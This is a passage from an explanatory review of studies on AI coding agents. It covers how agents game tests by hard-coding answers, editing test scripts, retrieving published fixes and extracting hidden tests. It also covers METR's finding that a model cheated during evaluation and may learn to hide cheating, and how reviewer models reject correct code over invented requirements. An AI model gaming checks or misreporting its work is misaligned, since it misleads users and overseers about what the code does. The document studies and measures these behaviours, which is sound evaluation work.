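Gabor and colleagues found held-out tests much less useful for detecting gaming. They gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with ten minutes for each. The agents could read and edit everything in their working folder, including the visible tests and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also looked for edits to the test files and had a model judge read the problem and the final code. People then reviewed the submissions that any of these methods flagged.

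Gaming the tests was rare on the 145 problems whose tests were sound. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers on one problem, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so on three. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, edited the test script once, although its solution was correct. Claude Code also submitted heuristic solutions to 30 problems.

The other nine problems had unfair tests. In one, many pairs of numbers were valid answers, but the test accepted only (20250126, 1). Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large enough to suggest that rejecting correct answers encourages gaming.

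On the sound problems, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of gaming. It had few cases to find, though, because only 12 of the 308 submissions in the judges' test set were confirmed cases, and most of those were on the nine unfair problems. With those problems included, GPT-5 missed two cases and raised three false alarms. It could also have missed cases that nobody discovered, because people only spot-checked the submissions that no method had flagged.

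The held-out tests misclassified more submissions. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these involved gaming and three were heuristic solutions, but the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. The held-out tests also accepted three of Claude Code's incorrect heuristic solutions.

This seems to conflict with SpecBench's reliance on held-out tests because the two studies address different questions. Gabor and colleagues want to know how the agent passed, which is often obvious from the code. Zhao and colleagues want to know whether the program works, and running it is the most direct way to find out. A judge reading a large database program could easily miss that grouping and joining don't work together, while a single query would expose the problem.

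EvilGenie's held-out tests are a random sample from the same set as its visible tests, so a shortcut that passes one group is likely to pass the other. SpecBench's held-out tests instead combine features in ways that its visible tests don't.

The judge's success may not carry over to larger projects. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the solutions that gamed the tests on contest problems, but on SWE-bench Sonnet caught 42–50% and Opus 57–65%. Opus, for example, accepted the backward-compatibility argument for the MySQL patch.

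When gaming is rare, a judge can flag more honest runs than gamed ones. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, which found gaming in 18 of 789 runs. The judge in that evaluation missed 16.7% of the gamed runs and flagged 4.6% of the honest ones. If those rates applied to all 789 runs, it would flag 15 gamed runs and about 35 honest ones, and a person would have to tell them apart. Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests, which take little compute, as a first filter to reduce calls to the judge.

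### Looking up the published fix

Another weakness of benchmarks built from old bugs is that the fix is usually public. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit by the coding software company Cursor. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at the model's highest effort setting, Max. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, Opus found the merged change or the corrected file on the web. In 9%, it found the fix in the copy of the project's history supplied with the task.

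Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except for downloading software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

With open access, Opus 4.8 Max solved about 637 tasks and looked up the fix on about 400 of them (63%), but it solved only about 100 fewer tasks in the sealed environment. If it still solved all the tasks on which it had not looked up the fix, it also solved about three quarters of the other 400 by itself. So looking up a fix doesn't show that the model couldn't have written one. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

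Looking up a fix differs from the other kinds of gaming because the resulting patch may be good. A programmer who found that someone had already fixed the bug would normally use that fix, but the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can fix the bug on its own. Retrieval may also help explain how models pass SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI judged broken, since the published fix contains any names or messages that the task description omits. A few runs went further, including one in which the agent obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the error message those tests checked for.

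Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells its own model, Composer 2.5, and recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But the audit is unflattering to Composer 2.5, which had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports no check of the auditing agent's classifications against human judgement, which is a more serious limitation. The results also depend on the setup. Agents tried to game the benchmark more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, and Cursor used older copies of the tasks, made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later project history.

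The post's title is also too broad. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 to 9.1 points in the sealed environment, depending on its effort setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost only 1.1 to 3.4 points.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

METR (2026) had a similar problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, the model used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

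The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to solve a task it might have solved honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest estimate would put it well beyond the range that METR's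 tasks can measure reliably.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It thinks GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card that the model cheated on some tasks.

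METR considers it a reassuring sign that this behaviour was easy to notice. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. The same doubt applies to Mythos Preview's lower rates of gaming on impossible problems, since the model could be gaming the tests less or hiding it better.

### Ways to reduce gaming

Zhong and colleagues tried several changes to the agent's instructions and access. The middle column shows how the cheating rate changed, and the last column shows the effect on the original, solvable tasks:

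| Change | Cheating rate on impossible tasks | Effect on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, contest problems | GPT-5: 92% to 1%; o3: over 85% to 33% | No significant change |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5: 66% to 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% | Not given |
| Permission to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12%; much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Relatively small loss |
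| Hidden tests | Close to zero | Fewer tasks solved |
| Read-only tests | Prevents edits to the tests, but not other tricks | Recovers the loss from hiding them |
| One submission instead of several | Average: 38% to 33% | Average success: 83% to 80% |

Stricter instructions take almost no effort to add, but they reduced this behavior far less on SWE-bench than on contest problems. The loosest prompt asked the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which is impossible in these tasks, so the contradictory request may explain part of the high rate under that prompt. But the rates for GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 85% even after the request to pass all the tests was removed. They fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3 only when the prompt told the model to stop, explain any flawed test, and not shape its code around the tests.

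An agent with permission to stop could end the run immediately, without passing the tests, by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. In a real project, someone would have to answer these requests, including any the agent made because it misunderstood a sound test.

Hiding the tests also removes feedback the agent could use to correct honest mistakes. This may matter little for strong agents fixing bugs, since Lin and colleagues found that running tests barely changed how many bugs such agents fixed. It could matter much more for an agent writing a whole program. The agent must also be unable to access the hidden tests, since GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract them.

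Read-only access to the tests still lets the agent use them as feedback, and it works best for models that cheat mainly by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1. ExecCritic's frozen tests give similar protection. Neither method stops an agent from writing code that works only for the known test inputs.

Better visible tests can help if the main problem is incomplete work, though someone has to write them. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. These figures are hard to interpret because harder visible tests can also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score, without improving the program.

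Giving the agent more attempts did not reliably close the gap either. In several settings, the worst gaps grew as the search continued, because the agent had more chances to find a program that scored well only on the visible tests.

An agent can also review its own work for signs of gaming. Zhao and colleagues tried this in an earlier study where agents had to improve the performance of existing code. They counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved but performance in a more realistic evaluation did not. A review after each improvement in the visible score reduced the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU code, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems. The review used extra computation but left the scoring unchanged, so a trick the agent missed still counted as progress.

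## Why reviewer models reject correct code

Because tests can accept patches that are wrong or that game the tests, some teams also have a reviewer model read the patch. In the simplest setup, the model gets the requirement and the code and can't run anything. It has to work out what the program should do, trace what the code does on inputs it generates, and decide whether any difference matters.

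Suppose the reviewer reads this correct version of the earlier `initials` function:

```python
def initials(name):
    return "".join(word[0] + "." for word in name.split())
```

A reviewer might reject the function on the grounds that two spaces in a row would produce an empty word and make `word[0]` crash. That would be true of `name.split(" ")`, but `name.split()` treats any run of spaces as a single gap. Running the function on such a name would show that it doesn't crash, but a reviewer that can't run it may still reject it.

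Rejecting code is also easier than accepting it, because a reviewer can reject code over one alleged failure but, before accepting it, must be satisfied that there are no failures.

### Three prompts on the same programs

Jin and Chen (2026) measured how often this kind of reviewer makes each mistake in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They used more than 700 short Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a small collection of algorithms with known bugs), and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each task. Five models judged the programs one at a time under three prompts. The first prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. The second also asked for a short explanation after the verdict. The third asked for a verdict and, if it was "no", an explanation and a corrected program.

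Each cell below gives the rates for the first, second and third prompts, in that order, as percentages:

| Model | HumanEval: correct code rejected | HumanEval: buggy code accepted | MBPP: correct code rejected | MBPP: buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 2.4 → 0 → 0 | 35.9 → 74.1 → 87.9 | 3.7 → 0 → near 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 2.4 → 1.2 → 0.6 | 58.5 → 55.7 → 62.3 | 6.6 → 6.9 → 5.4 |
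| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 8.5 → 7.3 → 5.5 | 34.7 → 35.1 → 39.6 | 10.3 → 11.1 → 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 17.1 → 6.7 → 6.1 | 74.7 → 91.9 → 88.2 | 3.6 → 0.4 → 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 14.6 → 4.9 | 60.9 → 47.8 → 74.3 | 5.3 → 7.1 → 4.3 |

All five models rejected more correct code with the third prompt than with the first, including on QuixBugs, where the third prompt's false rejection rates ranged from 32.5% to 77.5%. The models caught few additional bugs with the third prompt because they already caught most of them with the first. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted four of the 164 buggy programs with the first prompt and none with the third, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120.

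The second prompt had less consistent effects. Asking for an explanation greatly increased false rejections for GPT-4o and Llama but reduced them for Mistral on all three benchmarks. On HumanEval, Mistral also accepted more than twice as many buggy programs as before. Also asking for a fix increased false rejections for every model except Llama, which was already rejecting over 86% of correct programs.

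The exact rates are not very stable. When Jin and Chen used the third prompt again to test a filter that runs the code, Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 36.0% to 46.0%, Gemini's fell from 34.1% to 25.0%, and GPT-4o's hardly changed, at 70.7%. Gemini's new rates were slightly below its rates with the first prompt on all three benchmarks, so the evidence that the longer prompt makes Gemini stricter is weak.

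The results differ even more between papers. Jin and Chen's *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, a shorter paper from 2025, also tested GPT-4o on HumanEval's correct solutions with three such prompts. The false rejection rates were 47.6%, 78.0% and 89.0%, 16 to 21 percentage points higher than in the later paper. The prompts rank in the same order in both papers, so the direction of the effect on GPT-4o is better established than its size.

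### The faults that reviewers claimed to find

The second and third prompts asked the models to justify their rejections. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code by the main reason given. Four reasons account for 87.2% of them. The paper defines these categories without giving a worked example of each, so the last column applies the definitions to `initials`:

| Reason | Share | What the reviewer does | What it might look like |
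|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | Claims that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often without an input that would show it | "The function doesn't combine the letters correctly." |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | Rejects the code for breaking a rule that the task doesn't contain | "The initials must be capital letters." |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | Claims a mistake at the edge of a range, such as `<` instead of `≤` | "The loop leaves out the last word." |
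| Misread specification | 11.7% | Misunderstands or overlooks part of the requirement | "The function should return only the first and last initials." |

These reviewers mostly objected that the code would give wrong results, and rarely complained about style or speed. An objection about wrong results is more serious, and it could often be tested by running the code.

The largest category is the least informative because it covers any vague claim that the algorithm is wrong. The explanations also come disproportionately from some models and tasks. Llama produced 527 of the 2,018 logic-error explanations, while Gemini produced 220. Based on the rates in the table above, roughly three quarters of the false rejections under these two prompts were on MBPP.

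Jin and Chen's reviewer models gave their verdicts before explaining them, so the explanations may not describe why the models rejected the code. GPT-4o, which Jin and Chen used to compare each verdict with its explanation, found 61 contradictions in its own reviews. In 93% of these, the verdict was "no" but the explanation supported the code. It found 147 contradictions in Gemini's reviews, most of which accepted the code and then described a fault in it. Contradictions made up a small share of the reviews, so most false rejections came with an argument against the code.

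A reviewer model can be right to reject a program and still misdiagnose the bug. When GPT-4o rejected a buggy program under the third prompt, its explanation matched the known type of bug in only 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. It matched the symptom at least 94% of the time, but the symptom is easy to get right because most bugs cause "incorrect output".

### A lower threshold for rejection

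Two reviewers can be about equally good at telling correct code from wrong code but differ in how much doubt they need before rejecting a program, which can make them confusing to compare. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 492 blocks of AI-written code for HumanEval problems, of which 234 passed their tests and 258 failed. When the prompt included the problem description, GPT-4o judged 68.5% of the blocks correctly and Gemini 63.9%. A reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 52.4%.

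The models' ranking reversed on HumanEval's own 164 solutions, all of which pass their tests. Gemini wrongly rejected 33.3% of them and GPT-4o 57.9%. Cihan and colleagues suggest that performance may depend on the type of code. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o rejects more readily, which helps when more than half of the programs are wrong and hurts when they are all correct. GPT-4o was also more likely than Gemini to reject correct code on the 492 blocks, and less likely to accept wrong code.

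Jin and Chen argue that asking models for explanations and fixes makes them reject code on weaker grounds. A lower threshold for rejection should increase false rejections and reduce false acceptances, and both changes occurred in all five models on HumanEval and MBPP between the first and third prompts. If the longer prompt had only confused the models, both error rates should have risen.

Ambiguous requirements and faulty "correct" labels can't easily explain the change, because the tasks and labels were the same under every prompt. They could explain part of the starting level of rejection. Under every prompt, every model rejected correct code more often on MBPP than on HumanEval, and MBPP usually describes a task in a sentence or two, which leaves more to interpretation. An unclear requirement might also make a model more sensitive to a prompt that encourages doubt. Jin and Chen treat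 the benchmarks' reference solutions as correct but acknowledge that some may follow only one of several reasonable readings.

The third prompt asks for the verdict first, then for an explanation and a fix if the answer is "no". A "yes" would leave two of the three steps unused, and the model may take this as a hint that the code probably has a fault. Writing the explanation and fix can't have influenced the verdict, because the model writes them afterward.

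The experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from asking for a fix. About two thirds of GPT-4o's increase on HumanEval appeared when the prompt asked for an explanation but not a fix. The prompts also differed in length and wording, and none asked for a fix without an explanation. A useful control would be an equally long prompt that asked the model to explain its verdict, whether it accepted or rejected the code.

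### Reasoning before the verdict

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested more directly whether it matters if a model explains itself before or after giving its verdict. The benchmark has 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Reviewers see one module and its specification and can't simulate the module. The standard prompt asks for the verdict and then a short reason. Another version asks the model to trace the module's behaviour step by step before giving its verdict.

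This second version raised the accuracy of three models by 11 to 16 percentage points, mainly by reducing false rejections. Mahmud then changed the order and the tracing instruction separately for these three models. Putting the short reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Asking for a step-by-step trace after the verdict tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by 1 point. Because these models had already benefited, the gains are probably larger than a typical model's.

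Writing an explanation doesn't by itself make a reviewer reject more correct code. An explanation can help if the model writes it before deciding. In 15 answers with the standard prompt, a model gave its verdict, then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. When the reasoning came first, the models got all 15 right.

Jin and Chen (2025) found a similar result for software. In one prompt, they asked the model to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and then compare the two. They didn't ask for a fix. With this prompt, GPT-4o rejected 14.6% of HumanEval's correct solutions, compared with 47.6% when it gave only a verdict. However, they didn't test this prompt on buggy code, so GPT-4o may simply have become more lenient. Another prompt, in which they asked the model to list the requirements and check each one, reduced GPT-4o's false rejection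 rate on HumanEval from 47.6% to 28.0% but raised it on MBPP from 36.3% to 51.7%.

Asking the same model several times is unlikely to help much, because a model that misunderstands a rule of the language will usually misunderstand it each time. Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models and took each model's majority verdict. All five answers agreed on 93–94% of the modules, and accuracy either stayed the same or fell slightly.

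Other changes to a prompt's wording can also alter the verdict on the same code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code and added cues to the prompt, such as an appeal to authority or irrelevant information. The irrelevant information reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing generated tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Cues that favoured one option raised accuracy when that option was right and lowered it otherwise. The models had to pick one option, so the study gives no false rejection rate, but it shows that a reviewer's accuracy under one prompt may not carry over to another.

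*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a trade-off between finding faults and inventing them. OpenAI trained models to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and compared the critiques of the altered code. The critics helped people find bugs, but longer critiques were more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. A person can ignore a bad comment, whereas an automated pipeline that acts on the verdict may block the patch or send it back for changes.

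### How current reviewers compare

Jin and Chen's models are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and they judged short functions. Mahmud tested several newer models as well, with the same separation of reading from running. All the results below use the standard prompt, with the verdict first:

| Reviewer | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
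| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

The 12 models in the study rejected correct code 325 times and missed 59 bugs. The best reviewers rarely made either mistake, so a model can avoid frequent false rejections even without running the code. But GPT-5.4, also a recent model, rejected more than a quarter of the correct modules.

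The false rejections had causes similar to those in Python. Reviewers misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements about timing or resets, or objected to legal language features. Faulty labels seem to explain few of the false rejections. Only one module was misjudged by all 12 reviewers, and its specification conflicts with the reference code. The modules are short, at 6 to 134 lines, and most come from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training.

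Patches to real projects are a harder test. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that agents had written for Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All the patches passed the official tests. Using the stricter SWE-ABS tests and their own review of the labels, the researchers counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Unlike the reviewers above, these could search the repository and run code. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering:

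| Reviewer | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low, medium, high) | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 37, 26, 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2, 3, 3 | 36, 33, 27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2, 7, 4 | 43, 35, 28 |

These reviewers rejected 6% to 20% of the correct patches and accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong ones, the opposite balance of errors from Jin and Chen's reviewers. Several differences may explain this. The models are newer and could check their suspicions by running code. Guo and colleagues found that seeing a test result could correct a weak reviewer's verdict. The wrong patches were unusually subtle, since they had all passed the official tests. And the prompt told the reviewer to reject a patch only if it failed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

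That instruction may have set a high threshold for rejecting a patch. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made it wrong. The reviewer may have decided that the defect was outside the scope of the issue, which would often be reasonable. A model that checked the tests judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches. Shen and colleagues didn't vary the prompt, so they couldn't measure how much the instruction contributed.

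Raising the effort setting from low to medium made Opus a better reviewer but seems mainly to have made Haiku stricter. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches without rejecting any additional correct ones. Haiku caught 8 more wrong patches but also rejected 5 additional correct ones, so its balanced accuracy stayed at 58%. Some of those five rejections may be unreadable verdicts, which the study counts as rejections.

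The reviewers' mistakes also differ from those in Jin and Chen's study. In 18 of the 27 false rejections across all nine settings, the reviewer pointed to a real defect that the reference patch shares. In another 5, the defect was real but outside the issue, and in only one did the reviewer describe a defect that doesn't occur. Models made these classifications, and no person checked them. If the classifications are right, most of the reviewers' complaints were true, and the rejections count as false because the study's standard for a patch is the developers' own fix.

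The labels strongly affect the measured rejection rate in this study. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of the 90 original labels after collecting the verdicts, 8 from wrong to correct and 3 from correct to wrong. Sonnet at high effort rejected 6 of 30 correct patches (20%) under the old labels and 3 of 35 (9%) under the new ones. The researchers rechecked every label against written rules, but knowing the verdicts could still have biased the changes in the reviewers' favour. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a tool with this kind of reviewer, although the team concludes that none of the settings catches enough wrong patches to be a strong safeguard.

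Wrong patches were overrepresented in this sample. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of agents' Django patches that pass the official tests fail the stricter tests. At that rate, about a third of rejections by Opus at medium effort and almost three quarters of those by Haiku would be mistaken. These shares are rough estimates because the sample had only 35 correct patches.

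## What evidence helps a reviewer judge a patch

Guo and colleagues, who ran the Django `__isnull` experiment, tested what happens when a reviewer model gets more to go on than the issue and the patch. They distinguish three kinds of evidence:

- **Testimony** is the agent's own account, including its summary, the log of its work and the output of tests it ran.
- **Structured evidence** consists of notes that a program on the reviewer's side compiles from the issue, the patch and the log. The notes may point to possible gaps, but nobody has checked whether the gaps are real.
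- **Grounded evidence** is the result of a check that the reviewer's side ran, such as a test or a static analysis (a search for errors in the code without running it).

One example is a correct patch to PHP-CS-Fixer, a tool that rewrites PHP code in a standard style. In its summary, the agent claimed to have fixed the problem and added tests. The compiled notes included warnings that the patch changed a test file and that the changed lines contained words from the issue, such as "array" and "echo". A wrong patch could easily trigger the same warnings. The grounded evidence was two lines showing that the official fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests had passed.

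### The agent's log and unchecked notes

The study uses 411 traces from agents running on GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. The official tests determine which patches count as correct. Only two groups, totaling 213 traces, contain incorrect patches. The other 198 traces consist of 61 correct patches and 137 submissions with no code changes. The six reviewers range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. Each reviewer votes five times on a patch, and the majority decides.

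Most of the wrong patches left something out, which is hard to see in a list of changes. In a set of Django tasks, Llama accepted all nine patches with omissions when it saw only the issue and the patch. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B caught only 17% of omissions when it also saw the agent's full log, and the full log was not the best input for any of the six reviewers.

An accurate note naming the missing code helps a reviewer a great deal. The researchers deleted one branch from each of 15 reference patches, so they knew what was missing. With ordinary notes, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these omissions and Llama caught 7%. When the notes named the missing branch, both models caught all 15. Adding the same heading with nothing under it did not produce this gain.

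In a real review, nobody knows in advance what is missing. A program or model can only suggest possible gaps, and it will suggest some for correct patches too. On the real Django patches, GPT-4.1 with structured notes rejected 91% of the wrong patches and 86% of the correct ones. In the `__isnull` case, the notes mentioned that the agent's comparison could behave surprisingly for 0 and 1, and Llama rejected the patch. But with notes of this kind, Llama also rejected about three quarters of the correct GPT-5.4 patches.

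### Adding the official test results

Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers the results of the official tests. They tried this with and without the unchecked warnings, chose the better format for each reviewer on 32 Django traces, and tested it on 122 others. Of these, 90 had wrong patches or none at all and 32 had correct ones:

| Reviewer | Wrong patches caught: notes only → test results | Correct patches rejected: notes only → test results |
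|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% → 98% | 75% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 69% → 96% | 66% → 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% → 91% | 44% → 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% → 100% | 41% → 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% → 90% | 19% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% → 100% | 62% → 0% |

These results are an upper bound, because the reviewers saw the outcomes of the same tests that decide which patches count as correct. A one-line program that accepted a patch whenever both groups of tests passed would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can read a decisive test result and act on it.

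With the test results, Qwen 2.5 72B caught far more wrong patches but still rejected almost half of the correct ones. Guo and colleagues ran the model again and examined 198 of its mistaken rejections, and found that 173 contradicted the evidence the model had quoted. It wrote that the official tests had failed while quoting the lines that reported a pass. It also gave weight to the agent's own failed commands, even though some had failed only because of the agent's environment.

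Llama made the same mistake on the PHP-CS-Fixer patch. It voted to reject the patch all five times because it read the passing tests as failures, and in one vote it changed "passed" to "failed" in the line it quoted. Guo and colleagues think Llama confused the test results with the issue's description of the bug. Llama misread passes as failures on 10 of the 61 correct patches in the groups without wrong patches, while GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-4.1 never did. Once, Llama made the opposite mistake and accepted an empty submission, citing the pass-to-pass tests and ignoring the failed fail-to-pass tests.

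Larger models were not reliably better reviewers. Going from five votes to eleven changed the share of correct decisions by only one to three percentage points on average. If a test result is enough to decide whether to accept a patch, having a program act on it directly is safer than asking a model to read it.

### A cascade that works without the official tests

Guo and colleagues also built a cascade of checks that a project could use on a new bug. Each patch goes through these steps until one of them gives a verdict:

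1. **Empty patch:** If the agent changed no code, the cascade rejects the submission.
2. **Static error:** If static analysis finds an error that the patch introduced, such as the use of an undefined name, the cascade rejects the patch. Errors that were already in the old code don't count. Counting them would have rejected two correct patches in the Django set.
3. **Generated test:** Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the issue and the patch and writes a test, with up to three attempts. As in ExecCritic, the test must first fail cleanly on the old code. The cascade then runs the test on the patched code, accepting the patch on a pass and rejecting it on a failure.
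4. **Reviewer:** If no test qualifies, Llama 3.1 8B reads the issue, the patch, the log and any generated test. It votes five times to accept, reject or answer "uncertain". If "uncertain" wins or the vote is tied, the cascade abstains.

In one Django task, uploaded files could get different permissions depending on how Django had stored them temporarily. The generated test failed on the old code, where a file had permissions 0600 instead of 0644, and passed on the patched code. The cascade correctly accepted the patch.

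Results like this were rare. On 121 of the held-out GPT-5.4 traces (one could not be scored because a file was missing), the cascade caught 76% of wrong patches and rejected 66% of correct ones. On the 59 Gemini traces, it caught 80% and rejected 67%. The published rates and totals for the GPT-5.4 traces imply these counts:

| Step | Correct patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected |
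|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty patch or static error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Generated test | 3 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Reviewer | 1 | 19 | 8 | 44 |
| Total | 4 | 21 | 15 | 68 |

The cascade abstained on the other 13 patches, of which 7 were correct and 6 wrong.

The reviewer caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. It accepted one of the 27 correct patches that reached it. Almost all of the 15 submissions rejected in the first row were empty, so the static analysis decided the outcome of at most one patch.

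Overall, the cascade's verdicts gave a user very little information. Of the 19 patches it accepted, 15 were wrong, and it misjudged 36 of the 108 patches it decided (33%). A rule that rejected every patch would have misjudged 32 of 121 (26%), though only because about three quarters of the patches were wrong. Guo and colleagues report that no practical alternative they tested decided as many patches with an equal or lower error rate, but they didn't include this rule in their comparison.

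The main problem was a shortage of good tests. The automatic steps reached no verdict on 85 of the 121 patches. Rerunning 18 failed tests from the Django set in environments closer to the real ones produced no new verdicts. Giving the test generator more help with setup and repairs raised the number of patches that a test could decide from 13 to only 16 out of 32. The researchers had also worried that a generator that sees the patch might write tests that favour it, but they found no test that the agent's patch passed and the reference patch failed. Tests written without seeing the patch did worse.

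A stronger reviewer with tools might do better, but the study has only limited evidence of this. GPT-4.1, which could read, search and run code, decided 55% of a sample of 40 patches and was wrong on 36% of the ones it decided. In the same sample, the cascade was wrong on 46% of the patches it decided. GPT-4.1 ran less than one command per patch on average, so the study barely tested how well a reviewer could do by experimenting with the code.

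### What a generated test can show

The cascade was right 82% of the time when it rejected a patch for failing a generated test, but only 30% of the time when it accepted a patch for passing one. Guo and colleagues explain that a single test covers much less behaviour than an official suite. Failing a sound test shows that the patch breaks a requirement, but passing it shows only that the patch handles the case tested.

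A generated test can pass on an incorrect patch if it checks only some of the required behaviours. In one Django task, the test failed on the old code and passed on the agent's patch, but it checked only one required behaviour, and the patch failed the official tests on others. A test can also fail on a correct patch if it checks for more than the task requires. In another Django task, the generated test failed on both the agent's patch and the reference patch.

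The figures of 82% and 30% exaggerate how much more informative a failed test is than a passed one, because most of the patches were wrong to begin with. Of the 21 patches counted above that passed or failed a generated test, 16 (76%) were wrong. That share was 82% among those that failed and 70% among those that passed. Either result therefore only slightly changed the odds that a patch was wrong, and 21 patches are too few to show which result is more informative.

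The figures could reverse in a project where most patches are correct. If 80 of 100 patches were correct and the tests were as accurate as in the cascade, 85% of the patches that passed would be correct, but only 26% of those that failed would be wrong. Automatically rejecting a patch that fails a test therefore makes sense only if the test is reliable.

### Letting the reviewer abstain

A reviewer that may answer "uncertain" can leave difficult patches to a person or another check. To compare such reviewers, Guo and colleagues use two measures in addition to the catch rate and false rejection rate:

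- coverage = patches decided / all patches
- risk = wrong decisions / patches decided

The cascade decided 89% of the patches and was wrong on 33% of those. Other methods in the comparison had lower error rates on the patches they decided, but they abstained on 25% to 66% of the patches, which someone would then have to review. On patches that both the cascade and a reviewer with structured notes decided, their accuracy did not differ significantly.

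Abstaining helps only when the reviewer would otherwise misjudge the patch. GPT-4.1 often abstained on easy cases. When it saw only the patch, it abstained on 126 of the 137 submissions with no code changes, which a program can recognise immediately. With structured notes, it abstained on 40 of the 61 correct patches.

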